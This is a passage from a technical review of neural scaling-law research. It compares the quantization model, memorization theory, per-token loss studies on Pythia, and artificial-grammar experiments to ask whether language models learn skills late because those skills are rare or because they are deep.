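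The measured exponents differed from the predicted ones. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45. The networks learned rare subtasks sooner than predicted, with a subtask ten times rarer taking about 6.5 times as long to learn instead of ten times. When Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of α, the parameter exponent was somewhat lower than predicted for small values and higher for large ones. For small values, the loss also fell faster than predicted as data increased. The researchers suspect this happened because they recorded each network at its lowest average loss, before it had learned every subtask it could. When they included the subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew with the data roughly as predicted.

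### What the puzzles leave out

All 500 subtasks are equally hard, because each requires the parity of three bits out of the same 100 and so involves the same search and calculation. Only their frequency varies, so only frequency and chance could have determined the order in which they were learned. The experiment shows that frequency alone can produce both a smooth loss curve and sudden new abilities, but it cannot show whether difficulty matters, because the researchers did not vary it.

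Michaud and colleagues hold constant some quantities that could vary with a skill's difficulty. A network learns quantum k once D × p_k reaches τ, so a skill that needs ten times as many examples as usual is learned at the same point as an ordinary skill that is ten times rarer. Some skills might also take up more parameters than others. In the puzzles, a subtask with four relevant bits would have 3.9 million possible subsets, 24 times as many as one with three. If four-bit subtasks were common and three-bit ones rare, the network might no longer learn subtasks in order of frequency.

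Branwen's position and the quantization model can both be right. If deep skills need many more examples or much more room in the network, the model will learn them late even when they are common. Frequency will largely determine the order of learning if they need only slightly more, as it did in the puzzles.

The subtasks are also independent of one another, whereas a student has to learn multiplication before long division. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real quanta may depend on one another, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the theory for leaving such dependencies largely unexplored.

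### A power law from memorization alone

Two years before the quantization model, Marcus Hutter of DeepMind had derived the same data exponent for a learner that cannot reason at all. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, set out to find the simplest model whose error falls as a power law with more data. Each example has a single feature, such as a word, and every feature has one correct label. The learner stores all the pairs it has seen in a table. When a familiar feature comes up, it gives the stored label. When a feature is new, it makes an error. The expected error after n examples is therefore the probability that the next feature is new:

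expected error = Σ θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n

Here θ_i is the frequency of feature i, and (1 − θ_i)^n is the probability that it has not yet appeared. Ecologists have used the same mathematics to estimate the chance that the next animal they observe is from a species they have not yet seen.

Most errors come from features with a frequency of around 1/n, because the learner has stored nearly all of the more common ones and the much rarer ones hardly ever come up. If the frequencies follow a power law, with θ_i proportional to i^−(α+1), the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). The quantization model has the same data exponent, and Hutter's learner is the special case in which one example is enough to learn a quantum. Michaud and colleagues describe Hutter's model as arguably the closest earlier work. They added scaling with network size and tests on real networks, and they require many examples of each quantum,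 which makes the learning curve less dependent on chance.

Every entry in Hutter's table is equally hard to learn. A power law in the loss is therefore no evidence that a model is learning to reason more deeply, since memorizing rarer and rarer facts can produce the same curve.

The result depends on how the frequencies are distributed. With a limited number of equally common features, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, which is much faster than researchers observe in large networks. Hutter conjectures that any explanation of the slow improvement seen in practice requires data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something rarer left to learn. The calculation covers only how error changes with the amount of data, and Hutter had no indication that it carries over to other kinds of learners.

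### Why advanced mathematics comes late

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge applies a similar idea to language models in use, arguing in the blog post *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) that scaling laws are mainly a property of the data. Natural text and images contain patterns at every level of detail, from a few that explain most of the variation to a vast number that each explain very little. A network first learns the patterns that explain the most. A network ten times larger can learn about ten times as many patterns, but each additional one lowers the loss by less.

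Millidge's patterns may be divisible. A network learns all of them at the same time, each at a speed that depends on how much of the variation it explains. Mathematicians have proved this for linear networks, which can only add and scale their inputs. Millidge supposes it also roughly holds for the nonlinear networks behind language models.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that, contrary to common intuition, advanced mathematics is not inherently harder for a language model than celebrity gossip. A model trained on web text learns forum styles, news and gossip before any serious mathematics because the web contains so much more of them. The same model trained mainly on mathematics would learn it early, without needing to start with easier material as a student would. Millidge reports that ordering the training text from easy to hard generally makes models worse, and that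 developers save scarce, high-quality text for the end of training so that it has more influence on the model.

This would also explain why small recent models outperform much larger ones from a few years ago. In the quantization model with α = 0.083, making a skill ten times more common in the training text moves it up to about an eighth of its former rank. A network then needs a tenth of the text and about an eighth of the parameters to learn it, or roughly 84 times less compute. This calculation applies to a single skill, and a developer cannot make every skill more common at once because their shares of the text have to add up to 100 percent.

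Millidge also points out that good models often have a lower loss on mathematics and code that people find challenging than on random web pages. A textbook is easier to predict because it follows a formal style and a logical structure, while a blogger may change the subject or mention a friend by name. The lower loss is weak evidence that hard mathematics is easy for models, because a model can predict most of the words in a proof from their style and still miss the one step that required an idea.

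Even Millidge does not attribute everything to frequency. Millidge writes in the same post that the patterns models learn later "are rarer or have more moving parts", and having more moving parts is close to what depth means. The post has no measurements that separate rarity from depth, and Millidge introduces it as largely a practitioner's intuition.

### Other explanations of the same curve

Error can also fall as a power law without quanta. Hutter's paper reviews an older explanation from approximation theory. One can approximate a smooth function of d variables by dividing the space into a grid and storing one value per cell. With m cells, the error falls in proportion to m^(−1/d). This power law does not depend on separate skills or differences in frequency.

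The quantization model predicts that additional text will do little for a network that has no room for more quanta, because network size and training data both limit the same quantity, the number of quanta learned. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, a small network and a small training set each raise the loss separately, so additional text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the network.

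Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a formula based on this idea, which Michaud had derived earlier in 2026:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

U is the number of different tokens in the training set, and E, A, B and α are fitted constants. Xu and colleagues trained networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text between 100 and 400 million tokens, going through each text repeatedly. Larger networks benefited more from additional text, as the quantization model predicts. Michaud's formula had a typical error of 0.0125, compared with 0.0265 for the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, although Michaud's has one fewer fitted constant. A version with an adjustable transition between the two bottlenecks reduced the error to 0.0080.

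This is good evidence that parameters and data limit the same thing. It is weaker evidence that this thing is a list of skills because, as Xu and colleagues note, another theory published in 2026 leads to the same scaling behavior. Their networks and training sets were also tiny by current standards, and developers of large models have usually trained on most of their text only once.

The quantization model also cannot predict how quickly the loss will fall, since researchers have to infer α from the loss curve they want to explain. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim the first theory that predicts the data exponent of a modern language model without fitting anything to its loss. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens in the text weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token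 becomes to predict as the context grows. Neither measurement requires a list of skills or their frequencies.

### Skills that a model never learns

Even if the quantization model is right, a smooth loss curve does not prove that a network has learned every quantum up to some point in the sequence. By the formulas above, a network could miss one quantum in every M and still have the same scaling exponent.

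Suppose a network never learns quanta M, 2M, 3M and so on, however large it becomes. The tokens that depend on them make up a fixed share of the text, M^−(α+1), and the loss on these tokens never goes away. The rest of the reducible loss is (1 − 1/M) times what it would be if the network could learn every quantum, so it still falls in proportion to n^−α. With α = 0.083 and M = 10, the network would permanently lack the skill it needs for about 8 percent of tokens. A researcher who fitted a scaling law to its losses would find the usual exponent and a slightly higher floor, and would probably attribute the difference to the natural unpredictability of text.

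The missing quanta could be the ones that require the most reasoning. Their absence would show in the exponent only if they became more or less common further down the sequence.

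## How loss on single words falls across the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues knew which skill each example in the parity puzzles required, but ordinary text has no such labels. To test the theory on language, they recorded the loss on each token and compared it across models of different sizes.

They used Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. The seven models they compared have between 19 million and 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, which exclude the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The models were all trained on the same text, so differences between them come mainly from their size. Each model predicted about 10 million tokens from a part of the Pile set aside for testing.

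Across the six smaller models, the average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had measured a similar exponent, 0.076, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Michaud and colleagues excluded the largest Pythia model from the fit because it did not lie on the curve. Something may be odd about that model, or the loss may be starting to depart from the power law, which has to fail at some size because it includes no irreducible loss.

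*What scales in cross-entropy scaling law?* (2025) offers one explanation for such bends. It ranks all possible tokens by the probability a model gave them and records the rank of the token that actually came next. The loss then splits exactly into three parts. The entropy of these ranks falls as a power law with model size, while the other two parts show no regular trend. In small models this entropy makes up most of the loss, so the total loss closely follows a power law too. Its share shrinks in larger models, and the total loss departs from the power law.

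### Where the remaining loss is

In the Pythia models, near-zero losses are far more common than losses of any other size, and larger models reach them on a greater share of tokens. But these tokens add almost nothing to the average loss. Most of the average comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, depending on the model. A loss of 5 bits means the model gave the right token a probability of about 3 percent.

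Suppose a model's loss is 0.05 bits on each of 75 tokens and 7 bits on each of another 25. Its average loss is 1.79 bits, and the 25 badly predicted tokens account for 98 percent of it. Predicting the other 75 perfectly would lower the average only to 1.75 bits, so any large improvement has to come from the 25.

Some of those surprises may be irreducible, such as the name a novelist picks for a character. Others may fall on an obscure date that the model never stored, or on a step in a proof that it failed to work out. Branwen's argument holds only if a good part of the remaining loss comes from such failures of reasoning, while the quantization model could hold even if the loss came from obscure dates. The distribution of losses shows how large the surprises are, but not how many of them a better model could remove.

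One difference from the parity puzzles is that the Pythia losses do not form two separate groups. The puzzle losses did, because a network had either solved a subtask or was guessing. If language models also learn indivisible skills, the link between skills and tokens must be more complicated than in the puzzles.

Losses on single tokens also contain information about a model's abilities that the average loss leaves out. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast how well a language model would do on 66 tests later in its training. The network's inputs were the model's scores from the first fifth of the run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits a curve from average loss to test scores, was off by 3.56 points,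 even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss.

Token probabilities on web text helped much more on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, than on the MMLU exam questions, which draw on specialist knowledge. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.5 points with token probabilities and 1.8 points when the same kind of network was given only their average. On MMLU, the errors were 2.0 and 2.1 points.

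### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on single tokens from the smallest Pythia model to the largest and found very different curves. On some tokens, the loss stayed high and then dropped at one model size. More often, it fell at several sizes.

They borrowed two terms from genetics to describe this. Cystic fibrosis is monogenic because a single gene causes it, while height is polygenic because many genes influence it. A token is monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum. The number 4 at the start of a line would be monogenic if a model needed only the skill of continuing a numbered list to predict it. A polygenic token depends on several quanta that each help a little. After "The jury found the defendant not", a model may gain something from expecting an adjective, more from recognizing a courtroom, and still more from knowing the phrase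 "not guilty". If models acquire these skills at different sizes, loss on "guilty" falls gradually as size increases.

Most tokens appear to be polygenic. This explains why the losses do not form two groups, but it also makes the theory hard to test. A sudden drop in loss counts as learning one quantum and a gradual decline as learning many, so almost any loss curve fits the theory. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and acknowledged that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

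One way to test the idea is to look for separate steps inside a gradual decline in loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) did this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. Training moves all of a network's parameters at once, and they described this movement as a sum of movements in separate directions. They estimated how much each direction contributed to the fall in loss on each token, then grouped tokens whose losses fell at the same time along the same direction.

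They first tried this on a 9-million-parameter network learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When the researchers grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most 51 percent of any group. When they divided the loss by direction, one group was 97 percent carries. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the same method found groups that matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

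The addition result is stronger, because Kangaslahti and colleagues knew beforehand which digits needed a carry. It shows that a smooth loss curve on one token can hide a distinct skill. But anyone can split a smooth curve into steps in many ways, so the steps mean little without an independent label like the carry. Both networks were tiny, and the researchers followed them through training rather than comparing models of different sizes.

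### Are sudden abilities an artifact?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparently sudden jumps in ability are an artifact of how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to earn a point. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, its score rises from 3 to 59 percent, and most of that rise comes at the end. A continuous measure, such as the loss on each digit, would show steady progress.

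Michaud's reply concerns multiple-choice answers, which are a single letter, so a model doesn't have to get a whole string of tokens right and researchers can track its loss on that letter directly. Du and colleagues' results support this reply, since the probability their models gave to the correct exam answer stayed flat until the threshold. The scoring objection is also weak against sudden drops in the Pythia curves, because loss is a continuous measure.

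Chance is a bigger problem for those curves. The 2023 study had only one model of each size, and even models of the same size differ in their random starting values. If these differences happen to make one model unusually bad at a token and the next larger one unusually good, the loss seems to drop suddenly. Michaud and colleagues pointed this out and suggested training several models of each size from different starting values. When Michaud made this check in 2026, many of the apparently sudden drops proved to be gradual.

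That removes some of the best evidence for monogenic tokens, but each individual model could still learn suddenly. If models acquire a skill at different sizes depending on their seed, the average over seeds improves gradually even though every model either has the skill or lacks it. Testing for sudden learning therefore requires looking at how the results of individual models are spread.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network width. A researcher with one network of each size could have seen either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained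 when the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each sum.

Networks also needed more than one layer to solve sums longer than those they had trained on. Single-layer networks failed at these however wide they were, although they did perfectly on the trained lengths. This doesn't fit a simple picture in which every skill takes up the same number of parameters and can use any that are spare.

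Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized part of their upper layers, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 10 percent MMLU questions, the smaller models split into two groups. One scored close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because its models did not produce valid answers. The other scored 25 percent or more. All the larger models scored around 25 percent or higher. The split was also statistically significant in the models' losses.

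The failing models had not learned to answer in the required format, a skill that has little to do with law or medicine. So a real jump in a model's score on a difficult exam may come from a shallow skill. Raising the share of exam questions to 20 percent was enough for all 80 of the smaller models to learn the format, as expected if they had only needed more examples.

Michaud has since proposed a "weak" version of the quanta hypothesis and admits that no clean experiment could falsify it. The token curves show that models improve on different tokens at different sizes, which can be true whether or not each skill is indivisible. The order in which models learn skills and how often each one is useful matter more than indivisibility to the question of which skills come late.

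### Finding skills by their gradients

To measure how often each skill is useful, Michaud and colleagues needed a list of skills, which they tried to extract from a trained model using gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how a slight change in each parameter would change that loss. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the same parameters should matter for both, and the two gradients should point in similar directions.

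The procedure has four steps:

- Choose tokens that the model already predicts well. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens from the Pile on which the smallest Pythia model had a loss below 0.1 nats, a probability of more than 90 percent. They left out many tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the passage.
- Compute the gradient for each token and scale it to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
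- Compare every pair of gradients by the angle between them. The similarity is highest when they point the same way and lowest when they point in opposite directions.
- Sort the tokens into a chosen number of groups, such as 400, with spectral clustering, an algorithm that puts items with high mutual similarity together.

Many, but not all, of the groups corresponded to a recognizable skill. One contained numbers that continued a sequence, with a different number to predict each time. Another contained line breaks in fixed-width text, which the model could predict only by tracking the current line's length. In most groups, the model had to predict the same token every time, usually for the same reason. In a model trained on simple children's stories, the method found groups for the word "time" after "Once upon a" and for the comma after phrases such as "One day".

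*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by a different measure of a model's internal structure and found 510 groups in an even smaller Pythia model. In most of 30 randomly chosen groups, more than 90 percent of the tokens fit a single theme. The groups included prepositions, sentence boundaries, web-page tags and Python syntax.

These are mostly shallow skills, as one would expect of such small models. The models had already learned them, so we can infer little from them about what else a larger model would learn. Michaud and colleagues applied their method only to the smallest Pythia model because calculating and comparing gradients takes a lot of compute.

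### Do the skills follow the predicted power law?

If each group is one quantum, its size indicates how often the model uses that quantum. The quantization model predicts that, with a parameter exponent of 0.083 and groups ranked from largest to smallest, frequency of use should be proportional to rank to the power −1.083. On a log-log plot, this is a straight line with a slope of about −1.08.

Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 across groups ranked between 100 and 1,000. Because the right number of groups was unknown, they repeated the clustering with many different group counts and measured the slope of the outer edge of all the resulting curves. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and called the agreement very rough.

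That uncertainty allows for very different kinds of scaling. Learning ten times as many quanta would reduce the reducible loss by 9 percent at a slope of −1.04 and by 64 percent at −1.44, and both slopes are within 0.2 of the measured value. At the shallower slope, the rare skills added by each tenfold increase would together come up nearly as often as those added by the previous one. At the steeper slope, they would come up only about a third as often.

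The true uncertainty may be larger still. When Michaud and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on the parity puzzles, where they had set the slope to −1.4, they measured about −1.1, which is 0.3 too shallow. If the method had the same bias on language, the true slope would be even further from the prediction.

The sample was also small for measuring the slope. At the frequencies the theory predicts, the hundredth most common quantum should come up about five times in 10,000 random tokens, and the thousandth less than once. Selecting tokens that the model predicts well raises these numbers somewhat, but many of the groups used to measure the slope must still have contained only a handful of tokens. The result fits the quantization model but would also fit many other models.

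### Which tokens models learn late

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measured when models learn individual tokens without first dividing text into skills. It covered more than 110 training runs on Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. One run followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 billion tokens, and the others varied the amount of text or the size of the network, up to about 6 billion parameters.

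They described the loss on each token with an S-shaped curve:

loss at point x = final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(x − τ))]

Here x is the training step, the amount of text or the size of the model, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Δ is the total fall in loss, λ is how sharply the loss falls, and τ is the point where half of the fall has happened. Wang and colleagues call τ the token's learning time.

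Tokens differed mainly in when they were learned. When the researchers shifted the curves to line up the drops, the shapes were very similar. They could still reproduce how quickly the average loss fell after giving every token the same typical drop at its own learning time. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned later, roughly following a power law. The average loss therefore falls more and more slowly because fewer tokens are learned at each later stage, much as the quantization model predicts.

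The fits do not prove that the drops are sudden, since a stretched S-curve can also fit a slow decline. Each curve can also fit only one main drop, so it would miss the smaller drops in the loss on a polygenic token. But the timing does not seem to depend on the random seed. In the examples the researchers compared across three training runs, the loss on a given token fell at about the same training step each time.

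They then examined which tokens came late in training:

| Property of the token | Learned earlier | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the training text | Common tokens | Rare tokens |
| Context needed to predict it | A few preceding tokens | More than 256 preceding tokens |
| Type of text | Books, papers and general web pages | Reasoning, question answering and, last of all, code |

Mathematics and factual knowledge were in between. Loss did not fall more on the late types of text. For each of the seven types that Wang and colleagues compared, including reasoning and code, the median fall in loss was within 5 percent of the overall median. Learning to predict a token in a chain of reasoning thus lowers the average loss by about as much as learning to predict one on an ordinary web page, which is close to the quantization model's assumption that all quanta help equally.

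The order also depends partly on which training data developers choose. Wang and colleagues took a 290-million-parameter model at step 2,000 and gave it more of the text whose tokens it was due to learn by step 3,800. Its loss on the original text mixture then fell 11 percent faster.

In the table, the models learn rare tokens late, as Michaud and colleagues would expect, but also reasoning and long-range connections, as Branwen would. Wang and colleagues do not separate rarity from difficulty as causes. They define a difficult token as one the model learns late, and their explanation of the power law assumes that patterns built from more parts are individually rarer. A model may be late to learn a word that depends on a passage 300 tokens earlier because working it out takes several steps, or because that particular connection hardly ever occurs. In natural text, difficulty and rarity usually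 go together.

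## Rarity and depth separated in artificial tasks

In an invented language, researchers can independently set how often each rule applies and how many levels of rules lie between a text and its meaning. Experiments with such languages show that greater depth alone can delay learning, sometimes by as much as a large difference in frequency would.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that generates a string of symbols from a label. The label expands into a small group of symbols, each of those expands into another group, and so on through L levels. With groups of two, the string has two symbols after one level, four after two and eight after three. A network receives only the final string and has to identify the label.

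Every symbol has m possible expansions, called synonyms because they all mean the same thing at the level above. In the simplest version, each level has v different symbols, and there are also v labels. The rules are random, except that no group of symbols can come from two different parents. Once the rules are fixed, all m expansions of a symbol are equally likely.

Networks with more layers than the grammar has levels learned to identify the label after about v × m^L examples. For v = m = 25, that is 15,625 examples with two levels and 390,625 with three. The third level multiplies the number of examples needed by 25, although no rule becomes rarer. With groups of two, each pair of symbols still appears at a given position in one string out of 625.

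The network cannot succeed by memorizing strings, because the three-level grammar can produce about 153 billion of them and 390,625 examples cover fewer than three in a million. Networks with only one hidden layer did much worse, needing a large share of all possible strings even on two-level grammars.

An extra level requires more training examples because of how a network can discover synonyms. For any given label, two groups of symbols with the same parent appear equally often, while groups with different parents usually do not. With two levels and v = m = 25, the frequency of a pair typically varies between labels by about as much as its average. With three levels, it varies by only a fifth of the average, because more random choices separate the pair from the label. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference one fifth as large takes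 25 times as many examples. Once a network recognizes the synonyms, it can treat each pair as its parent symbol, which halves the length of the string and makes the remaining levels easier to learn.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues also built a version without these clues, in which every group of symbols appears equally often with every label. Deep networks did little better than guessing on this version, even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible strings. Parity is the simplest task of this kind. How much harder a problem becomes to learn as its depth increases therefore depends heavily on whether its parts give partial clues to the solution.

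### Rare rules in a deep grammar

The original grammar varies depth but not frequency. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, varied both. At one level of the grammar, they made the k-th most common expansion of a symbol appear with a probability f_k proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant. At the other levels, all expansions remained equally likely. They calculated that a network learns a rule after about

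v × m^(L−1) / f_k

examples. Frequency and depth multiply in this formula, so it gives an exchange rate between them. The table shows the result for v = m = 25 and a = 1.

| Expansion of a given symbol | How often the grammar chooses it | Examples needed, two levels | Examples needed, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 62% | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Fifth most common | 2.5% | 25,000 | 630,000 |
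| Rarest (25th) | 0.1% | 630,000 | 16 million |

The most common rule of the three-level grammar takes as many examples to learn as a rule 25 times rarer in the two-level grammar. In general, adding a level increases the number of examples needed as much as making a rule m times rarer. Knowing only when a network learned a rule is therefore not enough to tell whether the rule is rare or part of a deeper grammar.

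The average error follows from adding up the rules that the network has not yet learned. With P training examples and groups of s symbols, it is approximately

error ≈ s^(L−1) × (P / (v × m^(L−1)))^(−a/(1+a))

once P is much larger than v × m^(L−1). The exponent, a/(1+a), depends only on rule frequencies and is the same as in Hutter's theory of memorization and the quantization model. Depth mainly determines how long it takes before the power law begins. In the example above, the error starts to follow it only well beyond 625 examples with two levels and 15,625 with three. After that, four times as many examples halve the error in either grammar.

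Experiments with image-recognition networks, which suit the regular structure of these strings, matched the prediction. When Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart divided the number of examples by v × m^(L−1), the error curves for different values of m coincided. It made little difference whether the rare rules were at the top or the bottom of the grammar.

This weakens an argument for the quantization model. A researcher who measured only the later part of the curve would find the exponent Hutter derived for pure memorization, even though the network had to reconstruct a hierarchy to solve the task.

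### Why predicting the next token is different

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, hid the last symbol of each string and had networks predict it from the preceding ones, because language models do not receive a label for each text. All expansions were again equally likely.

Networks learned this task in steps, first using the last symbol's nearest neighbor, which comes from the same parent, and then symbols that share only a more distant ancestor with it. Learning to use the structure up to level ℓ takes a number of examples roughly proportional to v × m^(2ℓ−1). The table applies the researchers' formulas to one of the grammars they tested, with v = 32, m = 8 and groups of two.

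| Levels learned | Preceding symbols used | Examples needed | Possible last symbols, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

Each further level takes m² = 64 times as many examples, because two symbols are related through a common ancestor and another level adds a random choice among m expansions on each of the two branches between them. Each level learned reduces the remaining avoidable loss to about a quarter, so this loss falls as a power law in the number of examples, with an exponent of about 1/3.

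Every rule in this grammar is equally common, and the power law comes from depth. Hutter's theory produces a power law from differences in frequency alone. The shape of a loss curve therefore cannot show whether skills are learned late because they are rare or because they are deep.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart then made some of the rules rarer in this task too. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on four-level grammars with rule frequencies ranging from all equal to so uneven that one expansion was always chosen. The long-run exponent stayed the same. Rare rules still took longer to learn, but they changed only the shape of each step and the loss the curve eventually approached.

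Classification and next-symbol prediction differ in what remains to be learned late in training. To classify a string, a network has to connect the symbols at the bottom of the hierarchy with the label at the top. This takes many examples, but once the network can do it for common rules, most of its remaining errors come from rare ones. In next-symbol prediction, each level the network learns improves its predictions separately. After learning the structure of nearby symbols, it can still improve by using more distant ones, so the next level of depth limits its performance.

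Since language models predict the next token, the second result is the more relevant one, and it favors Branwen's view. But it depends on several simplifications:

- Every string has the same tree structure, and each group of symbols has only one possible parent. Real sentences vary in structure, and many words are ambiguous.
- Only one level has unequal frequencies. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart expect the main result to hold if all levels do, but they did not test this.
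- The theory assumes that a network learns a rule as soon as the data contain enough evidence for it. Nobody has proved this for the way deep networks are trained.
- The networks were large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of data limited them. The results therefore do not show what a network gains from having more parameters.

These grammars also simplify language by making distance and depth increase together, since symbols that are further apart are usually related through more levels. In ordinary text, a distant connection can be shallow. For example, a model may only have to copy a character's surname from a single mention 300 tokens earlier.

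Some evidence suggests that the mechanism also works in natural text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predict the data exponent from statistics of the text, assuming that more training data mainly lets a model use a longer context. They found that doubling the context takes about 3.4 times as much text for simple children's stories and 3.7 times as much for Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents, 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, agreed with those of models they trained from scratch. But the useful context in these experiments was only a few dozen tokens long, and they leave open whether the same holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

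### Skills that depend on other skills

In the original parity puzzles, the subtasks were independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) added tasks that build on simpler ones. In these, several control bits can be on at once, and the network has to give the parity of all the task bits that belong to the corresponding subtasks.

The main experiment had four basic subtasks with four bits each, and one composite task that combined all 16 bits. Each of the five tasks made up a fifth of the training examples. The networks learned the basic subtasks first, although the composite task was just as common as each of them. Of 40 networks with different random starting values, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million.

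The researchers then removed the basic subtasks, so that every example was of the composite task. None of the 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples. They did much worse than before, even though the composite task was now five times as common in the training data. The quantization model cannot explain this result as long as it treats skills as independent.

The basic subtasks probably help by breaking a nearly impossible search into manageable pieces. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that can already compute the four smaller parities only has to combine four values. Networks with two hidden layers also learned the composite task faster than those with one, as expected if the first layer computes the smaller parities and the second combines them.

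Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and are unsure how strong such effects are in practice. They point out that developers can train self-driving cars without first training them on a broad collection of text. The composite task is also just a longer parity, so its levels are not strictly necessary to solve it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* avoids this by instead combining the parities with NAND, a logical operation whose result depends on the order in which the parts are combined.

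Language models also tend to learn simple tasks before the composite tasks that combine them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found this pattern in nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, tested at about 20 points during training. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, while multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came last.

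These results are weaker evidence about depth than the parity experiment. The study counted a task as learned once a model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold. If a model gets each of two steps right 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 81 percent of the time. The composite task would then pass the threshold later even if combining the steps required no extra learning. The learning order was also no longer consistent across models when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's best score. And composite tasks are probably rarer in ordinary text than their parts, so the study does not separate depth from frequency.

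### The Domino effect

Learning one skill can delay learning another, even when the two are independent. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. It took about twice as long to learn the rarer task as the common one, although their frequencies would suggest ten times as long. The researchers call this sequence the Domino effect and also observed it in tasks that build on one another.

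They explain it as competition for the network's parameters. In their Resource model, the speed at which a network learns skill i is

η × p_i × u_i / (N₀ + Σ p_j × u_j)

Here p_i is the skill's frequency and u_i is the part of it still to be learned. The sum covers all skills, η is the overall learning speed, and N₀ is effort that benefits no skill. If one skill is far more common than the rest, it accounts for nearly the whole sum and receives almost all the progress. Once the network has learned it, its u is close to zero and the next most common skill receives most of the progress. If N₀ is negligible, each skill takes equally long to learn after the more common ones are learned, so learning the first two takes twice as long as learning the first alone, however rare the second is.

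The Domino model simplifies this further by assuming that skills are learned strictly one after another, which Liu and colleagues consider a reasonable approximation when tasks have a strong hierarchy. Frequency still determines the order in which independent skills are learned, but the wait for each skill depends on how many come before it. A skill that appears late in training may therefore be less rare than one would guess from its timing, or much rarer.

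How much rarity slows learning depends on the training method. In simulations with plain gradient descent, learning time was roughly inversely proportional to frequency, as the quantization model assumes. With a method that uses only the direction of each parameter's adjustment, the delay leveled off at a factor of two. Adam, which is widely used to train language models, was in between. This may help explain why, in the original parity puzzles, a subtask ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn.

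The Domino effect is probably weaker in language. In simulations with many skills, it was clear only for the first few, and only when frequencies fell steeply from one skill to the next. If the estimates from the Pythia models are roughly right, the frequencies of language skills fall slowly. The effect also concerns training time when examples are plentiful. It does not help a model learn something its training text hardly contains.

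### Combining skills without examples of the combination

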